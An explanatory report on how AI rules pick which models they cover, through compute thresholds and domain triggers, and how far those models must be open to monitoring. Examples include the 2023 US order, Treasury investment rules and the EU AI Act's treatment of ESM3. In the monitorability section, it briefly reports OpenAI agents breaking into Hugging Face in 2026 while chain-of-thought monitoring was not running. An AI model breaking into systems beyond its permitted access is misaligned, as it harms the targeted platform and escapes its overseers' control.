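# Regulating AI models by application domain: which systems are covered and how far they must be open to monitoring

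## Regulatory triggers and monitorability: the basic terms

Domain-based regulation of artificial intelligence applies legal duties to a system based on the field it serves, such as biology, medicine, hiring or driving. Legislators also use a newer approach, which selects AI models by the amount of computing used to train them. Either approach requires deciding which systems a rule covers and what their makers must record or show to others.

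The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model, one that can do many different tasks, poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The models behind leading chatbots are well above this threshold, but models that design proteins are usually far below it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites an estimate that specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the computing that general-purpose models need. A program that ranks job applicants may be smaller still, but its size has little to do with the harm it can do, since even a very simple program can mark down every woman it ranks. A threshold low enough to cover protein-design models would also cover many harmless language models, and it still wouldn't address the harm from hiring programs.

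### Kinds of trigger

A regulatory trigger is the condition that, once met, brings a system or its maker under a rule. Where the condition is a number, it is a threshold, which Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, define as a simple decision rule: compare a quantity with a fixed value, and give more scrutiny to whoever exceeds it. Other fields have long used the device. American banks with $250 billion or more in assets, for instance, come under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. For AI systems the main kinds of trigger are these:

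- Intended purpose: the rule covers a system because its provider offers it for a particular use, such as sorting job applications. The EU list of high-risk uses works this way.
- Training data: the rule covers a model because of the material it learned from, for example DNA or protein sequences.
- Compute: the rule covers a model whose training used more than a set number of operations. A US executive order of 2023 joined this to training data, with a lower number for models trained mainly on biological sequences.
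- Measured capability: coverage depends on how a model performs in tests, for example at finding flaws in software.
- The physical activity that follows: the rule leaves the software alone and applies to a later step in the world, such as an order for synthetic DNA or a drive on a public road.

A domain trigger is any trigger that depends on the field a system is built for, trained on or used in. A compute threshold alone is not a domain trigger, but it becomes part of one when a legislator sets a separate threshold for one field. Rules can also depend on the size of the firm. Bommasani and colleagues advise against this for AI because companies with few employees build some of the most influential models, and a size test would also cover large firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

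Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, reached a similar set of options by a different route. He argued that legislators should start from the risk they want to reduce and define a law's scope by whatever causes that risk, which may be a technical approach, an application (such as facial recognition) or a capability. He argued against using the term "artificial intelligence" to set the scope, because it covers both programs that play games and programs that diagnose eye disease.

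### Two errors of scope

A trigger is over-inclusive if it covers systems that need no regulation given the rule's aim, and under-inclusive if it leaves out systems that the rule should cover. Schuett links over-inclusion to the EU principle of proportionality, under which the Union may not go further than its objectives require, and under-inclusion to effectiveness. A definition can be both over-inclusive and under-inclusive. For example, defining AI as a system that achieves goals in the world covers a chess program but arguably leaves out a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because that car does not achieve its goal.

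With a single threshold, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. Heim and Koessler argue that a low compute threshold burdens firms whose models later turn out to be harmless, while a high one may miss dangerous models. Adding a second condition, such as the field, could avoid this trade-off, because the threshold could then be low for biology and high for everything else. In their account, this works only if more compute means more risk in that field and the number of developers above the threshold is small enough for an authority to deal with. In 2024, they were unsure that biology met either requirement.

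Rule-makers use proxies for risk, mainly because nobody can measure risk itself before a system is in use. A proxy is something measurable that correlates with risk to some degree. Training compute is linked to risk through three loose correlations: more compute goes with fewer prediction errors, fewer errors with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute is fit only as a first filter, to be followed by tests of the model, and that most legal requirements for AI should not depend on it. For bias in hiring, they would use the type of application instead.

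Bommasani and colleagues give three practical criteria for a proxy: when its value becomes known, how easily anyone can measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on all three. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips could in principle confirm it. Capability is more closely related to the danger, but nobody knows it until training is over, and experts disagree about which tests to trust. Developers know their training data early on, but outsiders often can't see it. Intended purpose is easy to read off a product description, but the provider writes that description. Timing also limits the duties a rule can impose, because a firm that discovers only after release that a rule covers it cannot go back and choose its training data more carefully.

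Training compute also leaves out the computing a model uses afterwards to answer questions, and some recent models gain much of their ability at that stage. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing thresholds don't cover this later computing, but still considers them a useful pre-screen.

### What a biological AI model is

Biologists write a protein as a string of letters, one for each amino acid, and DNA as a string in a four-letter alphabet. A biological AI model is trained mainly on such data to predict or design biological molecules. It may take in a sequence, part of a sequence or a three-dimensional structure, and it may produce a predicted shape (as the protein model AlphaFold 2 does), an estimate of how a mutation would change the molecule, or a new sequence. A biological AI tool is any software product built on such a model, including a website where a researcher pastes in a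 sequence and gets designs back.

A language model, by contrast, mainly takes in and produces ordinary text. A chatbot asked about a protein explains, summarises or suggests an experiment in words a reader can follow. A biological model usually produces a string of letters or a set of coordinates, and even a specialist may not know whether the output works until a laboratory has made and tested the molecule. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues write in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* that these models are meant to speed up laboratory work, or to do *in silico* (by computer only) what now requires living cells or test tubes. They add that data on sequences and structures is plentiful, but the models are limited by the scarcity of data on what molecules do.

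The two categories can overlap. Pannu and colleagues define biological AI models as those "trained on or capable of meaningfully manipulating substantial quantities of biological data", and the second half of that definition could cover a general chatbot that has become good at working with biological sequences. Developers have also connected chatbots to protein-design software so that users can ask for a design in plain English, and Pannu and colleagues saw early signs that such combinations would let less experienced researchers use powerful tools. A trigger applied to each model separately could miss what the two can do together.

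Biology has also long had its own argument about proxies. Biosafety rules have traditionally relied on lists of named pathogens. Lists are easy to follow, as Pannu and colleagues grant, but they adapt badly to new technology and can give a false sense of security, since a dangerous trait can be moved into an unlisted organism. For AI models, the group wants evaluators to test for capabilities, starting with those that could help to cause a pandemic. Capabilities seem the better target, but a trigger based on them is harder to administer because somebody has to build and defend the tests.

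### Estimating training operations

A compute threshold needs a way of counting. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, derive the usual estimate in a few steps. A model consists of parameters, adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from tokens, which are small pieces of text or sequence. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, roughly one multiplication and one addition. Working backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change costs about twice as much, so four more. That makes six operations per parameter for every token:

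training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* includes two of the worked examples from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). One is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives about 7.5 × 10²² training operations.

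The formula leaves out some operations, notably those whose number grows with the length of the text, but the omission is small. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations from the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count, a gap of about 6 per cent. The formula does need one correction for models that use only part of their network for each token, which is to count only the active parameters.

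A second method estimates training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of top speed actually achieved. The other example from the guidelines is a language model with only 1 billion parameters, trained for 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, for a total of 6.5 × 10²³ operations. An H100 can do close to 10¹⁵ operations a second, so that many hours at full speed would give about 1.3 × 10²⁴. The stated total is about half that, so the chips ran at roughly half their maximum speed, within the 20 to 60 per cent range that Erben and colleagues consider normal. They recommend that developers report both estimates, since a large mismatch would be a reason for an authority to look closer. A general threshold of 10²³, low enough to reach large biological models, would be over-inclusive because it would also catch this quite small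 language model.

There is less agreement on which computing to count. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run because, they say, later fine-tuning usually adds about 1 per cent. The AI Act's recitals also include fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. The case for ignoring later stages has weakened since 2024. Erben and colleagues report that about 20 per cent of the computing for DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning, was used after the main run.

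### Monitorability, monitoring and inspection

Once a rule covers a system, the next issue is what anyone can find out about its behaviour. Monitorability is how well an overseer could detect behaviour that matters from what the system exposes and records. Monitoring is the actual watching of a system in use, by its provider, its user or an authority. Inspection is an examination of the system, its records or its maker by an authority or auditor with a right of access. For a protein-design website the difference looks like this:

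- The site keeps a log of each request, with the account and the time, so misuse is open to detection (monitorability).
- A member of staff, or a program, reads the requests as they arrive and stops suspicious ones (monitoring).
- An official arrives with legal authority to examine the log and question the company (inspection).

Any of these can be missing while the others are in place. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI has said that its system for monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably have caught them had it been running, according to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026). The behaviour was monitorable, but nobody was monitoring it, and an independent investigation followed only afterwards.

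Computer scientists use "monitorable" in a stricter, yes-or-no sense. In *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, a property is monitorable for a given observer if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some possible further observations would settle whether the property holds. "The site never returns a sequence from a banned list" is monitorable, because one banned sequence would settle it. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not, because an unanswered request may still be answered later, and answering every request so far doesn't guarantee an answer to the next one. Lawyers need a broader definition, but it is still true for them that monitorability depends on who is observing and what they can see, and that some duties are written so that no log could ever show a breach.

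Records also matter for reporting. Bommasani and colleagues observe that a firm can report harmful incidents accurately only if it has the means to notice them. A firm that notices incidents may still not report them, and Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence of low compliance with mandatory reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

### Open weights

When a company offers its model through a website, every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can log the request, refuse it or close the user's account. If a developer instead publishes the model's parameters, known as open weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machine without sending requests to the developer. At most, the developer may learn how many people downloaded the files. It cannot recall the copies, and users can try to remove built-in safeguards by training the model further.

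Open release undermines some triggers as well as monitoring. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the makers of open models may not know how many users they have. To apply a threshold based on user numbers, authorities would then need another way to monitor the market. Duties on the developer have to take effect before release, through tests or the choice of training data. After release, duties have to fall on somebody else, such as the hospital that runs the model or the company that makes the DNA. One advantage of openness for oversight is that independent researchers can examine the model without asking permission, though they still cannot see what other people do with it.

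### Questions for each case

Laws and proposals on AI in particular fields differ a good deal in form, but readers can compare them by asking the same five questions about each.

1. What triggers coverage?
2. Who decides that a system is covered? If the firm alone decides, it may simply conclude that it is not. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York, where leaving the decision to the regulated firms led to widespread "null compliance".
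3. What must the system or its maker record?
4. Who may look at the records, and do they need the maker's consent?
5. What is the sanction for a firm that does not comply?

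## The 2023 US order: a lower computing threshold for biology models

In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that set one compute threshold for AI models in general and another, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, and directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from AI developers. It set no penalty of its own. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but the Treasury's rules on foreign investment kept a separate threshold for biology.

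### What the order required

Under Section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce was to define which models developers had to report. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations, and any model trained "using primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10²³.

The order contained no explanation of the lower figure. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological models need about a hundredth of the computing that general ones need. On that estimate, an equivalent threshold for biology would be 10²⁴, ten times higher than the one in the order.

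A company above either threshold had to tell the government, on an ongoing basis, about:

- its current and planned training, and the physical and digital security around it;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how the company protected them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. Until official guidance on such tests existed, this meant any tests the company had run on certain dangers, among them whether the model made biological weapons easier to develop.

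These duties concerned how a company built and guarded a model. They did not require anyone to log what users later asked it, so officials would have learned little from the reports about misuse after release.

Despite the numerical thresholds, it was also uncertain which developers and models the order covered. The order required "companies" to report models, whereas its neighbouring requirement to report large computing clusters also applied to individuals and other organisations, so a university laboratory could argue that it did not have to report its models. The order also defined the models in question, dual-use foundation models, as having "at least tens of billions of parameters". A biology model with 5 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens would exceed the threshold of 10²³ operations but be too small for that definition. One could read the interim thresholds as overriding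 the definition, but the Commerce Department never settled the point in a final rule.

### Models near the threshold

*Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a survey by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the fullest count of models near the lower threshold. It covers nearly a hundred models, which the researchers found by searching the literature, the leaderboards of common benchmarks and the most downloaded open-source protein models. They estimated training compute and plotted it for 46 systems published between 2018 and 2023. This kind of search finds well-known, mostly public models and would miss any that a drug company had trained for its own use.

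Epoch AI reports only one biology model above the threshold, xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese biotechnology company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula makes 6 × 10²³ operations, six times the threshold. The hardware provides a rough check on this estimate. The developers used 768 Nvidia A100 chips from 18 January to 30 June 2023. At full speed, about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, those chips could have done about 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. The estimate therefore implies that they ran at about 18 per cent of their maximum, just under the normal range of 20 to 60 per cent. The developers were still training the model when they described it, so the final total may be higher.

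More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. None of these biology models was large by the standards of language models. xTrimoPGLM-100B is roughly the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI released three years earlier. Firms such as Meta and Google DeepMind regularly use ten or a hundred times more computing power on other projects, so they could have crossed the biology threshold whenever they chose to.

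Epoch AI also estimated how fast training compute was growing. Many models in the database are tiny, which makes a single trend line fit badly, so the researchers dropped the smallest 20, 30 or 40 per cent of models from each year and fitted a line to the rest. They found that compute grew by a factor of between 8.7 and 10.4 a year. They admit they had no principled way to choose the cut-off, but the choice made little difference. At that rate of growth, a model at a tenth of the threshold would have a successor above the threshold in about a year.

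The survey also shows that one of the reporting duties, describing how model weights were protected, suited this field poorly. Developers of the vast majority of the models had put the code and weights online for anyone to download, so they would have had little to report.

### Evo 2 and the word "primarily"

Evo 2, a DNA model that the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released in February 2025, is a simple case for the threshold. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters and learned from 9.3 trillion tokens, each a single letter of DNA:

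6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (9.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations

Evo 2 used 22 times the computing set as the biology threshold and about a forty-fifth of the general one. All of its training data was biological, so it clearly meets the "primarily" condition. But it came out a month after the order was revoked, so the order never applied to its release. Evo 2 used less than four times the computing of xTrimoPGLM-100B, although it appeared some twenty months later. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but this increase is well short of eightfold growth a year.

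A model trained on a mixture of data is harder to classify. Epoch AI considers a general model trained with 10²⁵ operations, which would typically learn from about 10 trillion tokens. About 7 billion protein sequences are known. At an average of 200 amino acids each, and one token per amino acid, they come to 1.4 trillion tokens, so a developer could include every known protein and 86 per cent of the training data would still be something else.

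Suppose the developer includes less, so that a tenth of the data is biological. By the formula, a model that uses 10²⁵ operations on 10 trillion tokens has about 167 billion parameters. Each token takes the same amount of computing whatever its content, so the biological data takes a tenth of the total, or 10²⁴ operations. A developer who trained the same network on that data alone would have used ten times the lower threshold. The mixed model includes the same biological training but would not have had to be reported, because its data is not primarily biological and its total is below 10²⁶. If "primarily" means more than half, a developer could have used almost 5 × 10²⁵ operations on biology, nearly 500 times the lower threshold, without having to report.

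Meta's Galactica, a language model with 120 billion parameters, came close to falling within the order's biology category. Its training used more than 10²³ operations, and its training data included large protein and gene databases. Epoch AI concludes that it probably fell outside the category because most of that data was text.

The word "primarily" also allowed deliberate evasion. A developer planning 2 × 10²³ operations of protein training could add slightly more than that in ordinary text, double the computing bill and report nothing. On Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of full speed, the added text would take about 140,000 chip-hours, well under half of what the 1-billion-parameter language model in the European Commission's worked example used. The order also did not define how to measure the biological share of the training data. A token of English usually stands for several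 letters, while a token of protein or DNA often stands for one, so the same training set can be mostly biological when measured in tokens and mostly text when measured in characters.

An alternative wording would count only the operations spent on biological data. A threshold of 10²³ such operations would cover the mixed model and make padding pointless. It would also cover a chatbot trained with just over 10²⁵ operations if only 1 per cent of its data were biological sequences, even if the chatbot could do nothing useful with them.

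### The Commerce and Treasury rules

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, proposed a permanent reporting rule to replace the interim thresholds. The draft kept the general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but had no separate threshold for biology models. A model the size of Evo 2 would have been far below the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department issued a final rule.

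The biology threshold was in force for about fifteen months, too short to show much about how it worked. The one model that Epoch AI had found above the threshold came from China, where the US could hardly impose a reporting duty.

The Treasury used the same wording for a different purpose. Its *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products*, in force since 2 January 2025, restrict American investment in certain technology firms with ties to China, banning some deals and requiring investors to notify the Treasury of others. According to a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, the ban covers investment in a firm that develops an AI system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or with more than 10²⁴ "using primarily biological sequence data". Military and surveillance uses can also trigger the ban. The threshold for a notice is 10²³ operations,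 whatever the data.

So the biology threshold for a ban is a tenth of the general one, compared with a thousandth under the order. If a Chinese firm had trained Evo 2, an American could not have invested in the firm, while investing in one that trained a language model of the same size would have required only a notice. The narrower ratio also shrinks the gap for mixed models. A developer can use at most about 5 × 10²⁴ operations on biology without triggering the ban, which is five times the biology threshold, compared with 500 times under the order.

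The duty falls on the investor, not the maker of the model. After what the rules call a reasonable and diligent inquiry, investors must determine whether a deal is banned, allowed with notification, or unrestricted. To do that, they need the target company to reveal its training compute and data. The U.S. Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months, for semiconductors and AI together. The rules give the Treasury some information about who is paying for large models, but none about what the models do.

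Those regulations, proposed in October 2026 under a law that Congress had passed the previous December, would abandon compute thresholds. They would ban covered investment in any Chinese firm that develops any AI system, however small. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) quotes the Treasury's reason, that "no single measure, benchmark, or threshold is currently sufficient to distinguish advanced models". The National Law Review's *Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Bans Biotech and Chinese AI* explains that developers now also improve their models through methods such as synthetic data and new techniques applied after the main training run.

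Such a ban would make the separate threshold for biology unnecessary. But the Treasury also proposes to add biotechnology to the list of prohibited technologies. According to another National Law Review summary, that would include equipment for reading DNA, automated laboratories, "certain computational or bioinformatics tools", and the production of drugs, vaccines and biofuels. This very broad category would apply by domain, with no computing threshold. Treasury officials acknowledge that it could harm public health and have asked for comments on narrowing the part about drugs. Comments are due by 7 December 2026, and the law requires final rules by March 2027. According to Steptoe's *Treasury Proposes Expanded Outbound Investment Restrictions Under The COINS Act* (2026), the present thresholds stay in force until those rules take effect.

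### The argument over compute thresholds

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly want them as a first filter, for the practical reasons that Bommasani and colleagues give. Some evidence from biology also links model size to ability. Epoch AI notes that protein language models have gained a good deal from scale, and that xTrimoPGLM-100B does better on most benchmark tasks than ESM2-15B, a much smaller model from Meta. In 2023 the filter would have selected one model for a closer look and excluded nearly a hundred others, so the burden would have been small even if that model turned out to be harmless.

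The biology threshold could cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones, because it measures only how much computing goes into training, and much of the computing in biology goes into harmless material. About 97 per cent of the entries in UniProtKB, a standard protein database, come from cellular organisms such as animals, plants and bacteria, and 2 per cent come from viruses. Training on more of these sequences quickly raises the number of operations without teaching a model much about what makes a virus spread. A far smaller model trained on laboratory measurements of what makes viruses spread could be more dangerous and remain well under 10²³ operations.

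Fixed thresholds also become outdated. As training methods improve, developers can reach a given ability with fewer operations, so a threshold misses models that would have exceeded it a few years earlier. But computing also gets cheaper, so more firms can afford to train models above the threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, makes this second point against a draft federal safety bill that would reportedly treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his claim that the AI company Anthropic wrote the bill and that it would eventually cover much smaller firms. The leading models now use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

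The two complaints call for opposite changes, since better methods are a reason to lower a threshold and cheaper computing is a reason to raise it. The order let the Secretary of Commerce revise the number, and so choose between these changes as evidence came in. But revising the number can't fix a threshold that no longer separates dangerous models from safe ones, which is roughly what the Treasury now believes has happened with general AI systems.

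A low threshold for biology models would place the reporting burden partly on universities. Academic groups as well as companies had trained models with 10²² operations or more by 2023, and at the growth rates in Epoch AI's survey, many of them would soon have passed 10²³. A university group that has trained one protein model and posted it online generally lacks the lawyers and security staff that a large AI company has to write its reports. Exempting universities would remove this burden, but it would also exempt some of the most capable models in the field.

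### The 2024 proposal in *Science*

While the order was still in force, Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, proposed a narrower trigger together with much stronger duties. Their article appeared in the journal *Science* in August 2024. They would start with models that meet either of two conditions:

- very large computing resources, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, used on very large quantities of biological sequence or structure data;
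- a smaller amount of computing used on especially sensitive biological data that is not widely accessible, for example new data linking the genes of viruses to their capacity for pandemic spread.

The first condition drops the word "primarily", so a large mixed model could meet it. It also adds structure data, the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, which the order's wording left out. But the suggested number is a thousand times higher than the order's threshold for biology, and it would have exempted every biological model of the time. Applied to the models above, the tests give quite different results:

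| Model | Training operations | 2023 order | Treasury rules in force, if the developer were Chinese | *Science* proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10²³ | Above the biology threshold | Notice | Not covered |
| Evo 2 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Above the biology threshold | Ban | Not covered |
| Mixed model, a tenth biological | 10²⁵ | Not covered: data not primarily biological, and total below 10²⁶ | Notice; a ban if slightly larger | Not covered, unless it used sensitive data |

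With the number set that high, coverage depends mostly on the second condition, which is more closely tied to the source of the danger than a count of operations is. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that without good data on the traits of pathogens, models may struggle with the most worrying tasks, such as making a virus more transmissible. However, they give no figure for the smaller amount of computing, and somebody would have to decide which data counts as sensitive. Later proposals for tiers of pathogen data address that second problem. An authority would also have to verify what data a developer had trained on, which is harder to do from outside than verifying the hire of several hundred chips.

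If a developer met either condition, it would have a duty to report, and a federal agency would also have the model tested independently before release. The tests might check, for example, whether the model could plausibly help make a pathogen more transmissible or better at evading the immune system. Evaluators could use a harmless stand-in where a direct test would be dangerous. The agency would then presume in favour of openness, but could restrict access or require the developer to offer the model only through an online interface, which would make it possible to monitor later use.

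Bloomfield and colleagues defend the narrow scope by arguing that controlling a large part of AI research would probably do more harm than good. They accept that existing models may not be able to help much in creating a pandemic pathogen, but they want the rules in place before that changes. The rules would apply to both private companies and publicly funded laboratories. A US law would have had considerable reach, because all but two of the 20 models with the most training compute in Epoch AI's database had at least one author in the United States. The agency would have some freedom to revise the definition, because a model that runs laboratory experiments by itself might one day need testing even if its developer had never trained it on biological data.

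A model that is changed after release can fall outside both conditions. The developers of Evo, the predecessor of Evo 2, left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data as a precaution, and then published the weights. Within weeks, other scientists had trained it further on a harmless family of viruses that infect humans. This cost little compared with building a new model. If they had used a dangerous family whose sequences were already in public databases, the retrained model would still have met neither condition, because the computing was too small for the first and the data was too widely available for the second.

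## The EU rules on general-purpose models and the protein model ESM3

The European Union's AI Act has one chapter on AI models, and it applies only to general-purpose ones. The Act's list of high-risk uses, such as hiring, concerns finished systems. Unlike the US order of 2023, the Act has no separate compute threshold for biology, so whether it covers a biological model depends on whether a model that works only with proteins or DNA can count as general-purpose. Much of the debate concerns ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) would like the Act to cover ESM3 but conclude in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that it currently does not in any meaningful way.

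### How ESM3 works

ESM3 handles information about a protein's amino acid sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function. In *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024) describe converting all three into tokens, hiding a varying share of the tokens and training the model to predict the missing ones. A user can therefore supply part of a structure and a few keywords about function, and the model will fill in the rest of the protein.

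To test this in the laboratory, Hayes and colleagues used the model to design new green fluorescent proteins, the kind that makes some jellyfish glow. One of the 88 designs they made was about fifty times dimmer than natural fluorescent proteins but had an unusually different sequence. They had the model refine that design, made 90 more, and found a bright protein whose sequence is only 58 per cent identical to that of its nearest known relative. They estimate that natural fluorescent proteins this different from each other are separated by more than 500 million years of evolution.

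ESM3 comes in three sizes. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The larger two, with about 7 billion and 98 billion, are available only through the company's online interface, which applies safety filters to requests.

### The definition of a general-purpose model

Under Article 3(63) of the Act, a general-purpose model displays "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into many other systems. The definition leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

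Qureshi and colleagues think ESM3 clearly meets the integration requirement, since other software can take its output and rank or screen it. Its generality is harder to judge. ESM3 can invent protein sequences, predict a protein's shape, find a sequence that would fold into a given shape, and label what a protein does. These tasks differ, but all concern proteins, and nothing in the Act settles whether breadth within one field is enough.

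The Act's recitals, the numbered paragraphs that precede its articles and help courts interpret them, give mixed guidance. Recital 97 only restates the definition. Under recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as general. Even the smallest version of ESM3 fits this description fairly well, because predicting hidden tokens is a standard form of self-supervision, or learning from data without human labels. But recital 99 gives large generative models as the typical example and mentions text, audio, images and video as the content they produce. Qureshi and colleagues take this as a sign that legislators had in mind a much wider range of abilities, like those that come with human language.

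### The language criterion

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) replace this open question with a test that developers can apply themselves. The Commission considered it unfeasible to list every task a general-purpose model should perform, so paragraph 17 treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video. This number matches the US threshold for biology models but applies here to a quite different group.

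The Commission explains the second condition in paragraph 19. Models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and the Commission believes no other type of output brings such a wide range of abilities. Image and video models can do less, but the Commission includes them because their output can serve many purposes.

The largest version of ESM3 exceeds the compute threshold about tenfold but fails the language test, because it can accept and predict keywords about a protein's function but can't write sentences. The guidelines' examples do not mention proteins. The closest examples are models trained with 10²⁴ operations to play chess or to simulate weather or other physical systems, which the Commission excludes from the definition if they can do only a narrow set of tasks.

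Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, argues that the Commission could bring ESM3 under the rules on general-purpose models by clarifying the word "language" in paragraph 17, which does not specify human language. ESM3 reads and writes amino-acid sequences, and she suggests that their combinations carry meaning much as words do. She also maintains that ESM3 communicates, stores knowledge and reasons within its own field. A footnote in the guidelines partly supports her argument because it counts computer code as text, so the criterion already extends beyond the languages people speak.

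However, it is hard to find a reading of "language" that includes proteins but excludes other strings of symbols. Chess players also record games as strings of symbols, so a program that produces them would generate language on a broad enough reading, yet the Commission uses a chess-playing model as an example of one that does not. People also cannot converse in amino acid sequences, and conversation is presumably part of what the Commission means by communicating.

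Paragraph 20 allows exceptions in both directions, so a model that fails the test still counts as general-purpose if, "exceptionally", it displays significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also describes the test as "not an absolute rule". Hopkins thinks ESM3 could qualify this way, partly because biological models are easy to combine, with one model's output serving as the next one's input. Qureshi and colleagues are more doubtful, because a music model in the Commission's examples can sing lyrics but still falls outside the definition. They infer that a model with no human language at all clearly cannot qualify. But the Commission excludes the music model because it can do only a few things, not because of the type of output it produces. ESM3 can do more within its field, but Article 3(63) leaves open whether that is enough.

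In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether the Act applies to its model. Hopkins expects that makers of biological models may reasonably conclude that it does not. Developers do not have to notify the Commission about an ordinary general-purpose model, so a developer who reaches that conclusion need not tell anyone, and the Commission may never learn that the question arose.

### How much compute the open version used

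Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version of ESM3 exceeds the Commission's threshold by an order of magnitude, at 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations. That figure belongs to the largest version. Hayes and colleagues give it for ESM3 "at its largest scale", and Biohub's *ESM3*, the release post for the model, also pairs more than 10²⁴ operations with 98 billion parameters. For the 1.4-billion-parameter size, Hayes and colleagues list two training runs, and the usual formula reproduces their totals. For the longer run:

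6 × (1.4 × 10⁹) × (320 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ operations

| Training run | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Compared with 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, shorter run | 1.4 billion | 80 billion | 6.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.7 per cent |
| Small, longer run | 1.4 billion | 320 billion | 2.7 × 10²¹ | 2.7 per cent |
| Medium | 7.7 billion | 550 billion | 2.5 × 10²² | 25 per cent |
| Large | 98.5 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | 10.7 times |

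Even the longer of the two small runs used about 1/37 of the threshold. A model of that size would have to train on about 127 trillion tokens to use 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 165 passes through the 771 billion unique tokens collected for the largest version.

The correction does not change the main conclusion of Qureshi and colleagues, since ESM3 fails the language test at any size, but it does affect what should happen next. They focused on the open version because it is the easiest for a malicious user to copy and run, and that version also fails the compute test. If the Commission accepted protein sequences as language, the guidelines would therefore cover the large version, which runs behind a filter on computers the company controls, but not the open version, which anyone can download.

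The open version falls so far short partly because the Commission's threshold assumes that a model is trained on as much data as a language model. To put recital 98 into practice, the Commission chose 10²³ as the amount of compute typically used to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the formula, that amount of data is about 17 trillion tokens. Developers can find that much text, but the entire ESM3 collection is less than a twentieth of that size. A protein model can therefore have more than a billion parameters, as recital 98 requires, and still fall far below the compute threshold meant to implement that recital.

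The Commission first proposed a lower threshold of 10²², according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The medium version of ESM3 would have met that compute threshold, but the small version would not. The Commission explains in a footnote that its reference examples below 10²³ were research models from academic groups and non-profit organisations, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the Act should cover. Many biological models come from these kinds of groups.

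### Systemic risk

The duties most relevant to biological weapons apply only to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities at least equal to those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

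The largest version of ESM3 used about a ninth of the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Operations used to generate unpublished synthetic data also count towards the total, and ESM3 was trained partly on sequences that another model had generated. But generating those sequences would have had to take more than eight times as many operations as the training itself to bring the total to the threshold.

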